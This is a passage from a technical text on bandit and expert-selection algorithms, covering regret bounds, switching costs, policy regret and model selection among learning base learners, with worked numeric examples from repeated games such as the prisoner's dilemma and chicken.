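In a deterministic environment, each overestimate can mislead an optimistic agent only once. If the agent loses at most 50 units recovering from each mistake, then 15 wrong environments lead to a total recovery loss of at most 750 units. RLPA's assumption about the best policy similarly limits the loss from each change of policy.

An optimistic agent can lose all its future reward when it cannot recover from a mistake. In the earlier example where the right lever may stop both levers for good, the optimistic agent pulls that lever on its first step. In the bad environment it then earns nothing over 10,000 steps, while the Bayes-optimal agent earns 5,000. The optimistic agent would pull the right lever even if the designer gave the good environment only a one-in-a-million chance, because its rule ignores probabilities.

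The bounds for MERL and the optimistic agents don't count this loss, because an agent in a trap has no gap. Sunehag and Hutter note that an agent could destroy itself and have a perfect record from then on. Lattimore and colleagues regard this as a failure of the criterion, not of MERL.

As a remedy, Sunehag and Hutter suggest that the agent start pessimistically, by ruling out every action that would lead to disaster in any candidate environment, and then choose optimistically among the rest. With the destructive lever, this agent always pulls left and earns 5,000 units in either environment, which is half of what it could have earned if the right lever was safe. The remedy fails if every action is disastrous in some environment. For example, each environment in the earlier pair forever punishes the first action that the other rewards, so pessimism rules out both actions and the agent still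 has to choose one.

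## Black-box experts in environments that react

RLPA assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process. Suppose instead that the agent knows nothing about the environment, whose responses may depend on the whole history and which may contain another learning agent. The experts are black boxes. The agent can put one in charge for a while and add up the rewards, but it gets no predictions from the experts and never sees what the others would have earned.

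### Why one-step comparison favours defection

In the earlier example, the agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the experts "always cooperate" and "always defect". Each player earns 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and leaves the other with 0. If the agent picks an expert independently at every step, cooperating with probability $p$, then tit-for-tat also cooperates with probability $p$, because it copies the agent's last move. Cooperating then earns the agent $0.75p$ on average, and defecting earns $0.25 + 0.75p$.

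Defecting gives 0.25 more reward on the current step than cooperating, whatever the agent's probability $p$ of cooperating. Methods that compare experts one step at a time, such as EXP3 and EXP4, therefore lower $p$ until the agent almost always defects. But cooperating also raises the reward on the next step by 0.75, which a one-step comparison doesn't count. The agent's actual average reward is $0.25 + 0.5p$, so it falls as the agent learns.

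The agent can fix this by leaving the chosen expert in charge for longer. Over a block of $B$ steps, the cooperating expert earns $0.5B - 0.75$ more than the defecting one, whatever the agent did before the block. The difference is $-0.25$ for one step and $+0.25$ for two, so two steps are enough to reverse the ranking.

Some opponents require blocks longer than two steps. If the opponent cooperates only after $k$ cooperative moves in a row, a block that starts after a defection must be longer than $1.5k$ steps for cooperation to do better, which is at least five steps for $k = 3$ and 16 for $k = 10$. An agent that doesn't know $k$ can keep lengthening its blocks until they are long enough, whatever $k$ is.

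### The strategic experts algorithm

De Farias and Megiddo introduced this idea in 2003 with their Strategic Experts Algorithm, which divides the run into phases. In phase $i$, the agent picks an expert at random with probability $1/i$, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average reward so far. The $n$th time the agent picks an expert, it follows that expert for $n$ steps. Each expert's average covers only the steps when the agent followed it.

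For any opponent and any set of experts, the agent's long-run average reward is provably, with probability 1, at least as high as the highest average that any expert earned while in charge. For instance, if one expert plays the strategy with the highest guaranteed reward against every possible opponent, the agent averages at least that guaranteed reward in the long run.

The algorithm can be very slow because it explores rarely. Suppose the agent uses "always defect" in the first phase against tit-for-tat. Its first trial of "always cooperate" lasts one step, while the opponent is still retaliating, and records an average of 0. The second trial raises the average to 0.25, still just below that of "always defect". The third, which lasts three steps, raises it to 0.375 and puts cooperation ahead. With exploration at rate $1/i$, half of such runs need more than about 300 phases, or some 45,000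 steps, to reach the third trial.

In their follow-up paper, de Farias and Megiddo show that under this schedule, the number of phases needed to come close to the best expert can grow exponentially with the number of experts. If the agent instead explores with probability $i^{-\alpha}$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the growth is only polynomial. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the third trial in the example typically comes after about 15 phases, or roughly 100 steps.

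The agent can also do all its exploration at the start. This gives the best value of the bound, but the agent then can't notice if the opponent changes its behaviour later. Exploring at a constant rate lets the agent keep up with changes but causes a small permanent loss. If phases have a fixed length, the number of phases needed in both schemes grows only linearly with the number of experts, but the agent is no longer guaranteed to fully match the best expert. Against tit-for-tat, for example, "always cooperate" loses up to 0.75 at the start of each phase, which is 0.075 per step if phases last ten steps.

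### Follow or Explore, step by step

Poland and Hutter proved a rate of convergence for the same idea and extended it to infinitely many experts. Their algorithm, Follow or Explore, runs in rounds. In round $t$, it does the following:

1. Admit any expert whose entering time has come. An expert with prior weight $w$ enters in round $(1/w)^{16}$.
2. With probability $t^{-1/4}$, explore by drawing an expert from the admitted pool in proportion to prior weight.
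3. Otherwise, give each expert in the pool the score $\eta_t \hat L + \ln(1/w) - q$ and choose the expert with the lowest score. Here $\hat L$ is the expert's estimated total loss, $\eta_t = t^{-3/4}$ is the learning rate, and $q$ is a fresh random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
4. Put the chosen expert in charge for $t^{1/16}$ steps, rounded down, and add up its losses.
5. After an exploratory round, divide this loss by the probability of exploring with that expert and add the result to its $\hat L$. Leave the estimates of the other experts in the pool unchanged.

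The division in the last step keeps the estimates right on average, as in EXP3. With 16 equally weighted experts, the agent explores with a particular one in round 10,000 with probability $0.1 \times 1/16$, so it records a loss of 1 as 160.

The third step is a method called follow the perturbed leader. The random number $q$ makes the choice unpredictable, as Hedge's random draw does. The term $\ln(1/w)$ penalizes experts with little prior weight, and the chance that $q$ exceeds it is exactly $w$. Poland and Hutter preferred this method to exponential weights because its analysis stays simple when the learning rate changes over time, which it must if the agent doesn't know $T$.

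Late entry ensures that every expert in the pool in round $t$ has a weight of at least $t^{-1/16}$, which keeps the pool finite and prevents the estimates from growing too large. In each round that an expert waits to enter, the algorithm adds to that expert's $\hat L$ the largest estimate that any admitted expert could receive.

Growing blocks also increase the possible loss per block, which can reach $B$ units in a block of $B$ steps. The proof still works if the blocks grow slowly enough.

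### The bound and what it costs

For every expert, Follow or Explore has a regret over $T$ steps of order at most

$$\Big(\frac{1}{w}\Big)^{22} + \ln\frac{1}{w}\;T^{9/10}.$$

The bound holds on average and with probability tending to 1 as $T$ grows. It requires no assumption about the opponent, but it is weaker than it may look because it compares the agent with experts that take over from the agent's own history.

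The power of 22 comes from the waiting period. An expert waits for $(1/w)^{16}$ rounds, and by then the block length is $1/w$, the exploration rate is $w^4$ and the smallest weight in the pool is about $w$. The largest possible estimate is therefore $(1/w) \times (1/w)^4 \times (1/w) = (1/w)^6$. Multiplying this by the number of rounds waited gives $(1/w)^{22}$.

For an expert with weight 1/16, this constant is about $3 \times 10^{26}$. The entering times are just as impractical. After a million rounds, the pool contains only experts with a prior weight of at least 0.42, so it has at most two.

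When the list of experts is short, a designer can admit them all from the start. *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) treats this case for $n$ equally weighted experts, with blocks of $t^{1/8}$ steps. The regret is then of order $n^2 T^{9/10}$. For 16 experts, with the unstated constant taken as 1, this is less than the total available reward only after about $10^{24}$ steps.

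How fast the blocks grow also matters. With blocks of $t^{1/16}$ steps, every block is one step long until round 65,536. Until then, the agent compares experts one step at a time, which pushes it towards defecting against tit-for-tat. With blocks of $t^{1/8}$ steps, the blocks reach two steps in round 256.

The exponent 9/10 is partly an artefact of the proof, which uses a crude bound on the noise in the loss estimates. With a different argument, Poland and Hutter get any exponent above 2/3, but the power of $1/w$ in the first term grows as the exponent approaches 2/3. They also point out that 2/3 is nearly the best exponent possible for their design, because Follow or Explore learns only from exploratory rounds, and a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ is known for agents that get feedback only on rounds where they accept extra loss to get it.

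Poland and Hutter acknowledge that the algorithm is too defensive for most practical purposes. Even after identifying an expert as bad, it still explores at a rate of 10% at round 10,000 and 3% at round 1,000,000. They consider this acceptable only if all the experts are fairly good to begin with.

### Every program as an expert

The pool may draw on an infinite list, so Poland and Hutter can use every program for a fixed universal computer as an expert. The agent writes the history on the program's input tape and reads the program's recommendation from the output. The prior weights depend on program length, as before. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as any computable strategy, in the same sense as before.

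This agent is the counterpart of AIXI for experts instead of environments. Like AIXI, it is incomputable, because no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever produce an answer. But this is easier to fix than in AIXI, because the designer can cut off every program after, say, $2^t$ operations in round $t$. The agent is then computable and still competes with every strategy that meets the time limit.

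The result has little bearing on any real run. Poland and Hutter's 500-bit strategy, with its weight of $2^{-500}$, would enter the pool in round $2^{8000}$, a number with 2,409 digits. Even a two-bit program would not enter until about round 4 billion.

Better tuning could shorten these waits but not remove the problem. Under bandit feedback, the lower bound on regret for $n$ equally weighted experts grows as $\sqrt n$, so the regret due to an expert's low weight grows exponentially with the length of its program. Poland and Hutter conclude that such bounds can be relevant at most for small classes with equal weights.

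### Chicken and other simulations

Poland and Hutter tested the algorithm on repeated games with two moves per player, using the 16 tables of the running example as experts. They used faster-growing blocks of $t^{0.24}$ steps, which reach a length of five after about 2,800 steps, and a variant that learns from every round. They compared it with a Bayes-optimal agent that plans eight steps ahead and models the opponent as reacting only to the last round.

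In the game of chicken, two coauthors each try to leave the work to the other. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, an author who shirks while the other works earns 1, and the one who works earns 0.25. If both work, they earn 0.5 each, and if both shirk, there is no paper and they earn nothing. One of the simulated opponents is stubborn and works only after the agent has shirked three times in a row. Against this opponent, an agent that keeps shirking earns nothing for three steps and 1 per step from then on, while an agent that always works earns 0.25 per step.

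| Game | Opponent | Bayesian agent | Follow or Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Tit-for-tat | Learns to cooperate | Learns to cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates after three cooperative moves | Fails to learn cooperation | Learns to cooperate |
| Chicken | Gives in after three defections | Gives in itself | Holds out and wins |
| Chicken | The other learning agent | Usually wins | Usually gives in |

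The Bayesian agent was much faster where it succeeded. Poland and Hutter ran it for 100 steps in most games, but used 20,000 steps for runs that involved Follow or Explore. It failed against the more demanding opponents because success required planning through several unrewarded steps towards a payoff to which it assigned a low probability. The number of continuations to examine grows exponentially with the depth of the plan.

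Follow or Explore succeeded against these opponents because it keeps trying every expert for longer and longer blocks, whether or not the expert looks promising. But it plays almost at random early in the game, which was a disadvantage against the Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent quickly learned to shirk, and the best reply was then to work. In a minority of runs, Follow or Explore happened to shirk often enough that the Bayesian agent started working instead.

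The more persistent learner did better against a fixed stubborn opponent, while the faster one did better against another learner. Poland and Hutter therefore doubt that any balance between exploring and exploiting is best in general. The games were small, with only ten runs each, but the mechanism is clear enough that this conclusion seems likely to hold more widely. Two copies of Follow or Explore usually ended up defecting when they played the prisoner's dilemma against each other, so longer blocks do not ensure cooperation between learners.

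### When the actual-history guarantee is enough

Follow or Explore's bound applies the actual-history yardstick to whole blocks. For each block, it compares the agent's reward with what an expert would have earned by taking over at the start, after the agent's earlier actions, and keeping control until the end. As before, this doesn't count any lasting damage from those earlier actions, even in Poland and Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, where a single wrong action brings the maximum loss forever.

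The blocks grow to bring this yardstick closer to the standalone one. Against tit-for-tat, "always cooperate" earns at most 0.75 less in a block than if it had always been in control. The difference per step therefore shrinks to zero as the blocks get longer, but slowly. Blocks of $t^{1/16}$ steps are still only two steps long after a million steps, so the difference can be as large as 0.375 per step.

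De Farias and Megiddo state the general condition through what they call an expert's achievable value. A number $\mu$ is achievable if, after any history whatsoever, the expert's expected average reward over the next $s$ steps is at least

$$\mu - \frac{c}{s^\tau}$$

for some constants $c$ and $\tau$. For "always cooperate" against tit-for-tat, $\mu = 0.75$ with $c = 0.75$ and $\tau = 1$, because the opponent forgives after one step. If the agent keeps exploring but does so in a vanishing share of phases, its long-run average reward is at least the highest achievable value among the experts. The standalone yardstick is therefore within reach if the best expert's achievable value equals what it would have earned alone.

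Poland and Hutter give a similar condition for Markov decision processes. If some computable strategy can always reach an optimal sequence of states within a fixed number of steps, the Follow or Explore algorithm with all programs as its experts is optimal in the long run.

The condition depends on the experts as well as the environment. Suppose the class contains "always defect" and an expert that cooperates in the first step of the run and afterwards copies the opponent's last move. If the copying expert is in control from the start, it earns 0.75 per step against tit-for-tat. But if it takes over after both players have defected, the two keep copying each other's defection, and the expert earns 0.25 per step forever. One trial of "always defect" can therefore reduce the agent's payoff by 0.5 per step for the rest of the run, even though tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after a single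 cooperative move. Adding "always cooperate" to the class solves the problem. A designer should include experts that can repair a bad situation, even if other experts would do just as well from a fresh start.

Against some opponents, no method can guarantee doing as well as the best expert. In an example from de Farias and Megiddo, the opponent in a coin-guessing game has a secret string of heads and tails. It plays at random for as many steps as the string is long. If the agent's choices over those steps match the string exactly, the opponent then plays tails forever and is easy to beat. Otherwise it keeps playing at random. An expert that happens to play the right string does very well on its own, but the agent has only one chance to choose that expert and gets no hint beforehand.

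### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues' 2012 paper studies policy regret, which is regret against the standalone yardstick. It finds de Farias and Megiddo's results hard to compare with regret bounds because de Farias and Megiddo use their own measure in place of regret. Arora and colleagues also object to the assumption that an agent can learn an action's true value at any point in the game by repeating it for long enough. For their own results, they instead assume a limit on how long the opponent remembers.

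Without such a limit, no agent can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps. The proof uses the earlier example in which one bad first action ruins every later step. For any agent, some opponent makes the agent's most likely first action the bad one. With 16 possible actions, that action has a probability of at least 1/16, so the agent loses at least about 625 units on average over 10,000 steps.

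Policy regret can also grow linearly with time even when no single action is fatal. Suppose an opponent simulates EXP3 on the agent's history and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it. If the agent is running EXP3, its probabilities even out, and with two actions it loses about half a unit per step forever. If the agent had repeated either action throughout, the simulated EXP3 would have kept lowering that action's probability, and the loss would have faded.

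An opponent has memory $m$ if the loss at each step depends only on the agent's current action and the $m$ before it. Tit-for-tat has memory 1. For such opponents, Arora and colleagues show how to convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret. The agent divides the run into batches of $b$ steps and repeats one action throughout each batch. It then gives the algorithm a single number, the average loss over the batch. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, and $b$ is greater than $m$, the policy regret is at most

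$$b\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{b}\right) + \frac{Tm}{b} + b.$$

The first term is the algorithm's ordinary regret over $T/b$ rounds, each now lasting $b$ steps. The second covers up to $m$ steps at the start of each batch when the opponent is still reacting to the previous one. The third covers an incomplete batch at the end. Longer batches make the first term larger and the second smaller. If $R(J)$ grows as $\sqrt J$, the best batch length is proportional to $T^{1/3}$, and the policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$.

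For EXP3 with $k$ actions, the main term of the bound is $(m+1)(7k\ln k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. With the two constant experts and 10,000 steps against tit-for-tat, the batches are about ten steps long and the bound is about 2,000 units. An agent that always defects has a policy regret of about 5,000, so the bound guarantees that the batched agent does much better. With 16 constant experts, the bound is about 6,300 units over 10,000 steps and 135,000 over a million.

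The agent doesn't need to know $m$, but the theorem applies only if the batches are longer than $m$. If the agent knows $m$, it can leave the first $m$ steps of each batch out of the average. The underlying algorithm then receives only losses that don't depend on its past actions. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, this makes the bound grow as $m^{1/3}$ instead of $m+1$.

The theorem compares the agent only with constant actions. When an expert's advice depends on the history, the relevant memory is the combined memory of the opponent and the expert. This can be unlimited even if each has a memory of only one step, as with the copying expert above.

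### Why switching is expensive

Arora and colleagues left open whether $T^{2/3}$ was the best possible rate. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that it is, up to logarithmic factors. They studied a very mild reaction, in which all the losses are fixed in advance but the agent incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action, like an investor who pays a fee to change advisers. This opponent has memory 1, so the lower bound also applies to policy regret against the class of opponents with bounded memory.

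In their construction, all actions have the same loss at each step except one, whose loss is lower by a small amount $\epsilon$. The common loss drifts up and down over time. While the agent stays with one action, changes in that action's loss reflect only the drift. The agent can learn which action is better only by switching and comparing the losses just before and after, and each comparison is noisy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, finding the better of two actions takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ switches. If $T$ is a million and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the agent can either lose about 10,000 units by switching enough to find the better action, or lose up to about 10,000 units by using the wrong one.

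The hard part of the proof is choosing the drift. If the common loss were independent noise, the agent could take each action for a long stretch and compare the averages, hardly ever switching. An ordinary random walk prevents this, but it eventually leaves the range from 0 to 1. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) had to allow losses that drift out of this range to prove an earlier lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$.

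Dekel and colleagues use a random walk that moves on many time scales at once. The loss at step $t$ equals the loss at an earlier step plus a little noise. Changing the last 1 in the binary form of $t$ to 0 gives the number of that earlier step, so step 180 builds on step 176. The loss at any step is a sum of at most $\log_2 T + 1$ noise terms, so it is unlikely to leave the allowed range. Each switch also gives the agent only about $\log_2 T$ useful comparisons.

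For $k$ actions, the resulting lower bound on regret is $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(100\log_2 T)$. With 16 actions and a million steps, this is only about 13 units, so the theorem gives a minimum growth rate for regret but not a useful estimate of the loss a designer should expect.

With full feedback, regret grows only as $\sqrt{T\ln k}$ even when switching actions is penalized, because the agent can compare actions without switching. According to Dekel and colleagues, the problem with switching penalties was the first known case in which bandit feedback changes how regret grows with time, not just how it depends on the number of actions. They also show that any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ in the ordinary bandit problem, such as EXP3, can be forced to make a number of switches almost proportional to $T$.

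RLPA's regret grows as $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, even though its environment reacts to its actions. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because RLPA assumes that the rewards come from a fixed random process. It can therefore run each policy for long stretches and compare their average rewards, much like an agent facing independent noise.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the remaining logarithmic factors. For $K$ actions and more than a few steps per action, the lowest possible worst-case regret, including switching costs, is of order

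$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)}.$$

Repeating a single action throughout each block is therefore slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times within a block, at random times, and compares the average losses before and after a switch over windows of 1, 2, 4 and more steps. The steps closest to the switch get the most weight, because the drift has had the least time to change there.

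For 16 actions and a million steps, the logarithmic factor is about 5, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants, so the real saving may be smaller. The method also doesn't apply directly to opponents such as tit-for-tat. Just after a switch, such an opponent is still responding to the previous expert, so the observations that Gan weights most heavily would be the most misleading.

### Comparing the rates

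The following table leaves out all constants and logarithmic factors.

| Growth of regret | Method and yardstick | Regret after 1,000,000 steps | Steps until the average loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T^{1/2}$ | EXP3, actual history, one step at a time | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | Batched EXP3, standalone, bounded memory | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $T^{9/10}$ | Follow or Explore, actual history, block by block | 251,000 | $10^{20}$ |

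With constants included, the bounds for 16 experts after a million steps are about 9,400 units for EXP3 and 135,000 for batched EXP3. The bound for Follow or Explore, again taking its unstated constant as 1, is about 64 million, far more than the million units available. EXP3 has the smallest bound but the least useful guarantee, since it meets that guarantee against tit-for-tat by defecting.

Batching is clearly better for a short list of constant experts and an opponent with a short memory. Follow or Explore needs no limit on the opponent's memory, no fixed $T$ and no finite list of experts, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful for runs of any realistic length. Even a $T^{2/3}$ bound is large when there are many experts. With 1,000 constant experts, the bound for batched EXP3 is about 730,000 of the million units.

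## Choosing among experts that are still learning

An expert can itself be a learning algorithm, such as EXP3 or posterior sampling, that does poorly at first and improves with experience. Researchers call such an expert a base learner, and the agent that chooses among base learners is a selector. Under bandit feedback, a base learner normally improves only when the selector uses it. If the learner that would have been best starts poorly, the selector may stop using it before it has enough experience to improve.

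Suppose one learner always earns 0.6 per step. Another earns 0.5 per step during its first 500 uses and 0.9 after that, so on its own it would earn 8,800 over 10,000 steps. A selector that tries each for 400 steps and then commits to the one with the higher average picks the first learner and earns 5,960. Its standalone regret is 2,840, but its actual-history regret is only 40, because the second learner never earned more than 0.5 per step in the 400 steps it was used.

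EXP3 can fail in the same way if it treats the learners as bandit arms. *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) points out that EXP3's guarantee compares it with how well the learners did during the run, when each had only part of the experience. With full feedback the problem disappears, because every learner can learn from every step and Hedge can choose among them.

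### When no selector succeeds

Agarwal and colleagues give an example with four actions and two learners in which every selector fails. In one environment, the first two actions have losses of 0.1 and 0.2, in an unknown order, and the last two have losses of 0.3 and 0.4. In the other environment, the two pairs swap losses. Each learner has its own pair. It tries one action on the first step, works out from the loss which of the two is better, and repeats the better one forever. If it gets no usable result on the first step, it picks between its two actions at random for the rest of the run.

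The learner with the better pair has a regret of at most 0.1 when run alone. But a selector can use only one learner on the first step, and in at least one of the environments it uses the wrong one with probability at least 1/2. If it does, the right learner guesses forever, which loses about 500 units over 10,000 steps.

This example relies on the learner's clock continuing to run while the learner is unused, so a selector that could pause the learner would have no difficulty. However, Singla, Hassani and Krause (2017) prove in *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* that pausing is not enough when losses change over time, even if the sequence of losses is fixed in advance.

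In the proof, one learner runs Hedge on two actions and the other always takes a third action. Over 12,000 steps, Hedge's second action always has a loss of 0.5. Its first action has a loss of 1 for 3,000 steps, 0 for the next 3,000, 0.5 for the next 5,000, and 0 for the last 1,000. If the Hedge learner sees every loss, its two actions are tied after 11,000 steps, and it soon switches to the first.

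But the selector has to leave the Hedge learner unused for about 1,000 steps of the first action's first run of zero losses, or the selector would have large regret on another sequence it must guard against. The Hedge learner doesn't see the results of those steps, so the first action looks 500 units worse to the learner than it is. The learner therefore sticks with the second action almost to the end, and the selector's regret is at least about 455 units. Over longer sequences, the regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. The result holds even if the selector knows both algorithms and sees the loss of every action.

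Singla and colleagues' remedy is for the selector to sometimes withhold feedback from the learner it has chosen. Their algorithm, LearnExp, chooses among $N$ learners much as EXP3 does, but gives each a probability of at least $\eta/N$. When it chooses a learner that had probability $p$, it passes on the feedback with probability $\eta/(Np)$. Each learner therefore learns from any given step with the same probability, $\eta/N$, and gets an even sample of the whole run instead of a record with long gaps.

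If the best learner's own regret grows as $T^\beta$, LearnExp's regret grows as $T^{1/(2-\beta)}$. This is $T^{2/3}$ for learners such as Hedge and EXP3, whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$. The theorem requires each learner's performance to degrade smoothly as its feedback becomes sparser, a property that Singla and colleagues prove for a broad family of gradient-based methods. With 16 learners, 10,000 steps and all constants set to 1, each learner would learn from only about 73 steps, and the regret would be about 2,900 units.

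### Corral

Corral, a selector by Agarwal and colleagues, rescales feedback instead of discarding it. Like EXP3, it records a loss of $\ell$ as $\ell/p$ for the learner it used, where $p$ is the probability with which it chose that learner, and as 0 for the others. The learners receive these values as feedback, which becomes very noisy when $p$ is small.

The learners therefore have to tolerate noise. Let $\rho$ be a learner's largest value of $1/p$ during the run. The learner is stable with exponent $\alpha$ if rescaling multiplies its regret bound $R(T)$ by at most $\rho^\alpha$ on average. EXP4 has $\alpha = 1/2$, so if $p$ falls as low as 1/100, its bound grows by at most a factor of ten. The learners in the four-action example are not stable, because a single unexpected loss makes them fail.

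Stability doesn't help if the selector lets $p$ become tiny, as EXP3 does. Suppose there are two learners, the learning rate is 0.01, and one learner's estimated total loss is 1,000 units above the other's. EXP3 then uses the worse learner about once in 22,000 steps. Corral would use it about once in 11 steps at the same learning rate, because it makes $1/p$ grow in proportion to a learner's loss instead of exponentially. Whenever a learner's probability falls well below its previous low, Corral also slightly raises the learning rate it uses for that learner, so that the probability can recover quickly if the learner improves.

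For $M$ learners with $\alpha = 1/2$ and a learning rate $\eta$, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{M}{\eta} + \eta T + \eta R(T)^2,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{M/T}$ keeps the growth at $\sqrt T$ if the best learner's own regret grows as $\sqrt T$. Earlier selectors of this kind only managed $T^{2/3}$. Corral can also choose among copies of Thompson sampling with different priors, which helps a designer who can list several plausible priors but can't decide between them.

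### Regret balancing

If rewards come from a fixed random process, a paused learner misses nothing, and the selector can judge learners by their average rewards. For this case, *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (2020) proposes using the learner with the lowest estimated total regret so far. A learner's total is low if it performs well or if the selector has rarely used it, so the rule both exploits and explores. However, the designer has to know a regret bound for the best learner.

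Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, give each learner its own regret bound, which may be false. A typical bound is $d_i\sqrt n$ after $n$ uses, where $d_i$ is the learner's regret coefficient. The selector always uses the learner whose bound is currently lowest, so the bounds never differ by more than 1. A learner with coefficient 2 gets four times as many steps as one with coefficient 4, because $2\sqrt{400} = 4\sqrt{100}$.

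The selector also tests the bounds against each other. Suppose a learner with coefficient 2 has averaged 0.5 over 400 uses. Its bound allows a total regret of 40, or 0.1 per use, so if the bound is true, the best possible average is about 0.6. If another learner has averaged 0.8 and chance can't explain the difference, the first learner's bound must be false, and the selector permanently drops that learner.

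If at least one learner's bound is true, and $d$ is that learner's coefficient, the selector's regret is of order

$$dM\sqrt T + d^2\sqrt{MT}.$$

The first term arises because the selector keeps $M$ bounds at roughly the same value, and none of them exceeds about $d\sqrt T$. The second comes from learners with false bounds that have not yet failed the test. Such a learner's regret per use can be about as high as the good learner's, which is $d/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ uses. But if its claimed coefficient is 1, the selector uses it about $d^2$ times as often as the good learner. After $m$ uses, its total regret is then about $md/\sqrt{m/d^2} = d^2\sqrt m$. Summing over the learners gives at most $d^2\sqrt{MT}$.

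If every learner with a false bound loses at least a fixed amount per step, the selector drops all of them after a limited number of uses, and the second term then barely grows.

### Estimating the coefficients from data

Theoretical regret bounds are usually much too high, and a selector that relies on them wastes steps. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023) removes the need for bounds supplied in advance. Its algorithm D³RB starts every learner with a low coefficient, usually 1. When a learner fails the test, D³RB doubles that learner's coefficient instead of discarding the learner. It then gives the learner fewer steps but can still choose it later. A second version, ED²RB, estimates the coefficient directly. A learner whose average is 0.1 below the best after 400 uses has an estimated coefficient of $0.1 \times \sqrt{400} = 2$,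 before allowing for chance.

The bounds have the same form as before, but $d$ now describes how the best learner performed in this run. This matters for learners whose results vary a lot. For example, a learner that explores too little may find the best action early or get stuck on a bad one. With several copies of such a learner, the selector can favour a lucky one and do better on average than any single copy.

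The table below gives the average regret over 100 runs in three of the six experiments. The learners in the first column are copies of the same algorithm. In the second column they differ in how much they explore, and in the third they differ in how many features of each action they consider. UCB, an optimistic bandit method, picks the learner whose average reward has the highest upper confidence bound.

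| Selector | Identical copies | Amount of exploration | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| D³RB | 431 | 1,608 | 1,733 |
| ED²RB | 560 | 1,413 | 1,556 |
| Regret balancing with preset bounds | 6,452 | 3,452 | 4,223 |
| Corral | 5,498 | 2,807 | 3,166 |
| EXP3 | 5,892 | 3,007 | 3,315 |
| UCB | 574 | 918 | 3,932 |

The gains over preset bounds are large, although the environments are simple and synthetic. Regret balancing with preset bounds needed several copies of each learner to cover the possible coefficients, and this greatly increased the number of learners to try. UCB did best in the second experiment despite having no guarantee for learners that change, but it did poorly in the third.

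### A Bayesian selector

A designer with a prior over environments can estimate each learner's regret in another way. Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Bayesian Online Model Selection*, have the selector draw an environment from its current belief at every step. It then calculates how much regret each learner's past actions would have had if that environment were the true one. This number is the learner's potential,

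$$\phi(i) = \sum_{\tau \in \text{uses of } i}\big(\tilde\mu^* - \tilde\mu(a_\tau)\big),$$

where $\tilde\mu(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ in the drawn environment and $\tilde\mu^*$ is the highest such average. The selector uses the learner with the lowest potential.

Suppose two levers have averages of 0.8 and 0.5 in the drawn environment. One learner has pulled the worse lever 30 times in 100 uses, so its potential is 30 × 0.3 = 9. The other has pulled it 20 times in 40 uses, so its potential is 20 × 0.3 = 6. The selector uses the second learner because its potential is lower. That learner has done worse per use, but it has been used fewer times. If each learner always pulls a single lever of its own, the rule reduces to Thompson sampling.

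The analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a correct prior. By the posterior sampling lemma, the selector then picks each learner with exactly the probability that it has the lowest true regret so far. Afshar and colleagues state a bound on the regret averaged over the prior of order

$$dM\sqrt T + \sqrt{MT},$$

where $d$ is now the best learner's coefficient in the least favourable environment. The bound has no $d^2$ term.

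One step of the proof appears to be incomplete. It assumes that the learner with the lowest total regret has regret at most $d\sqrt n$ after $n$ uses, but the paper establishes only $d\sqrt t$, where $t$ counts the steps of all the learners together. Suppose a poor learner has a regret of 1 on each of its 9 uses, while a learner with coefficient 1 has a total regret of 10 after 100 uses. The poor learner has the lower total, but its regret of 9 is far above the assumed bound of $\sqrt 9 = 3$. Such imbalances produce the $d^2$ term in regret balancing, so the better bound is doubtful until someone fixes this step.

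In experiments, the selector performed nearly as well as the best learner when the candidates differed in how much they explored. In an "information lock" problem, three otherwise useless levers encode which of eight ordinary levers is best. There, a selector choosing between Thompson sampling and a learner designed to read the code had lower regret than Thompson sampling alone. Selection can therefore add exploration that Thompson sampling lacks, provided one of the learners is designed to do it.

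Afshar and colleagues also tested shared data and wrong priors, using four Thompson sampling learners on two levers for 5,000 steps. By default, the selector updates its belief on every result, but each learner updates only on its own. Giving every learner all the results improved the selector's performance in all four combinations of right and wrong priors. The selector could recover from a prior that favoured the wrong lever if one of the learners had the right prior, but it did poorly when all the priors were wrong. The theorem does not cover shared data or wrong priors.

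### Comparing the bounds

With 16 learners, 10,000 steps and a best coefficient of 2, the bounds come to the following figures if one ignores constants and logarithms.

| Method | Growth of regret | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Best learner alone | $d\sqrt T$ | 200 |
| Corral, with $\alpha = 1/2$ | $\sqrt{MT} + d^2\sqrt{MT}$ | 2,000 |
| Bayesian selector | $dM\sqrt T + \sqrt{MT}$ | 3,600 |
| Regret balancing | $dM\sqrt T + d^2\sqrt{MT}$ | 4,800 |

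The best learner alone would average a loss of 0.01 per step after 40,000 steps. The regret-balancing bound reaches that level only after about 23 million steps.

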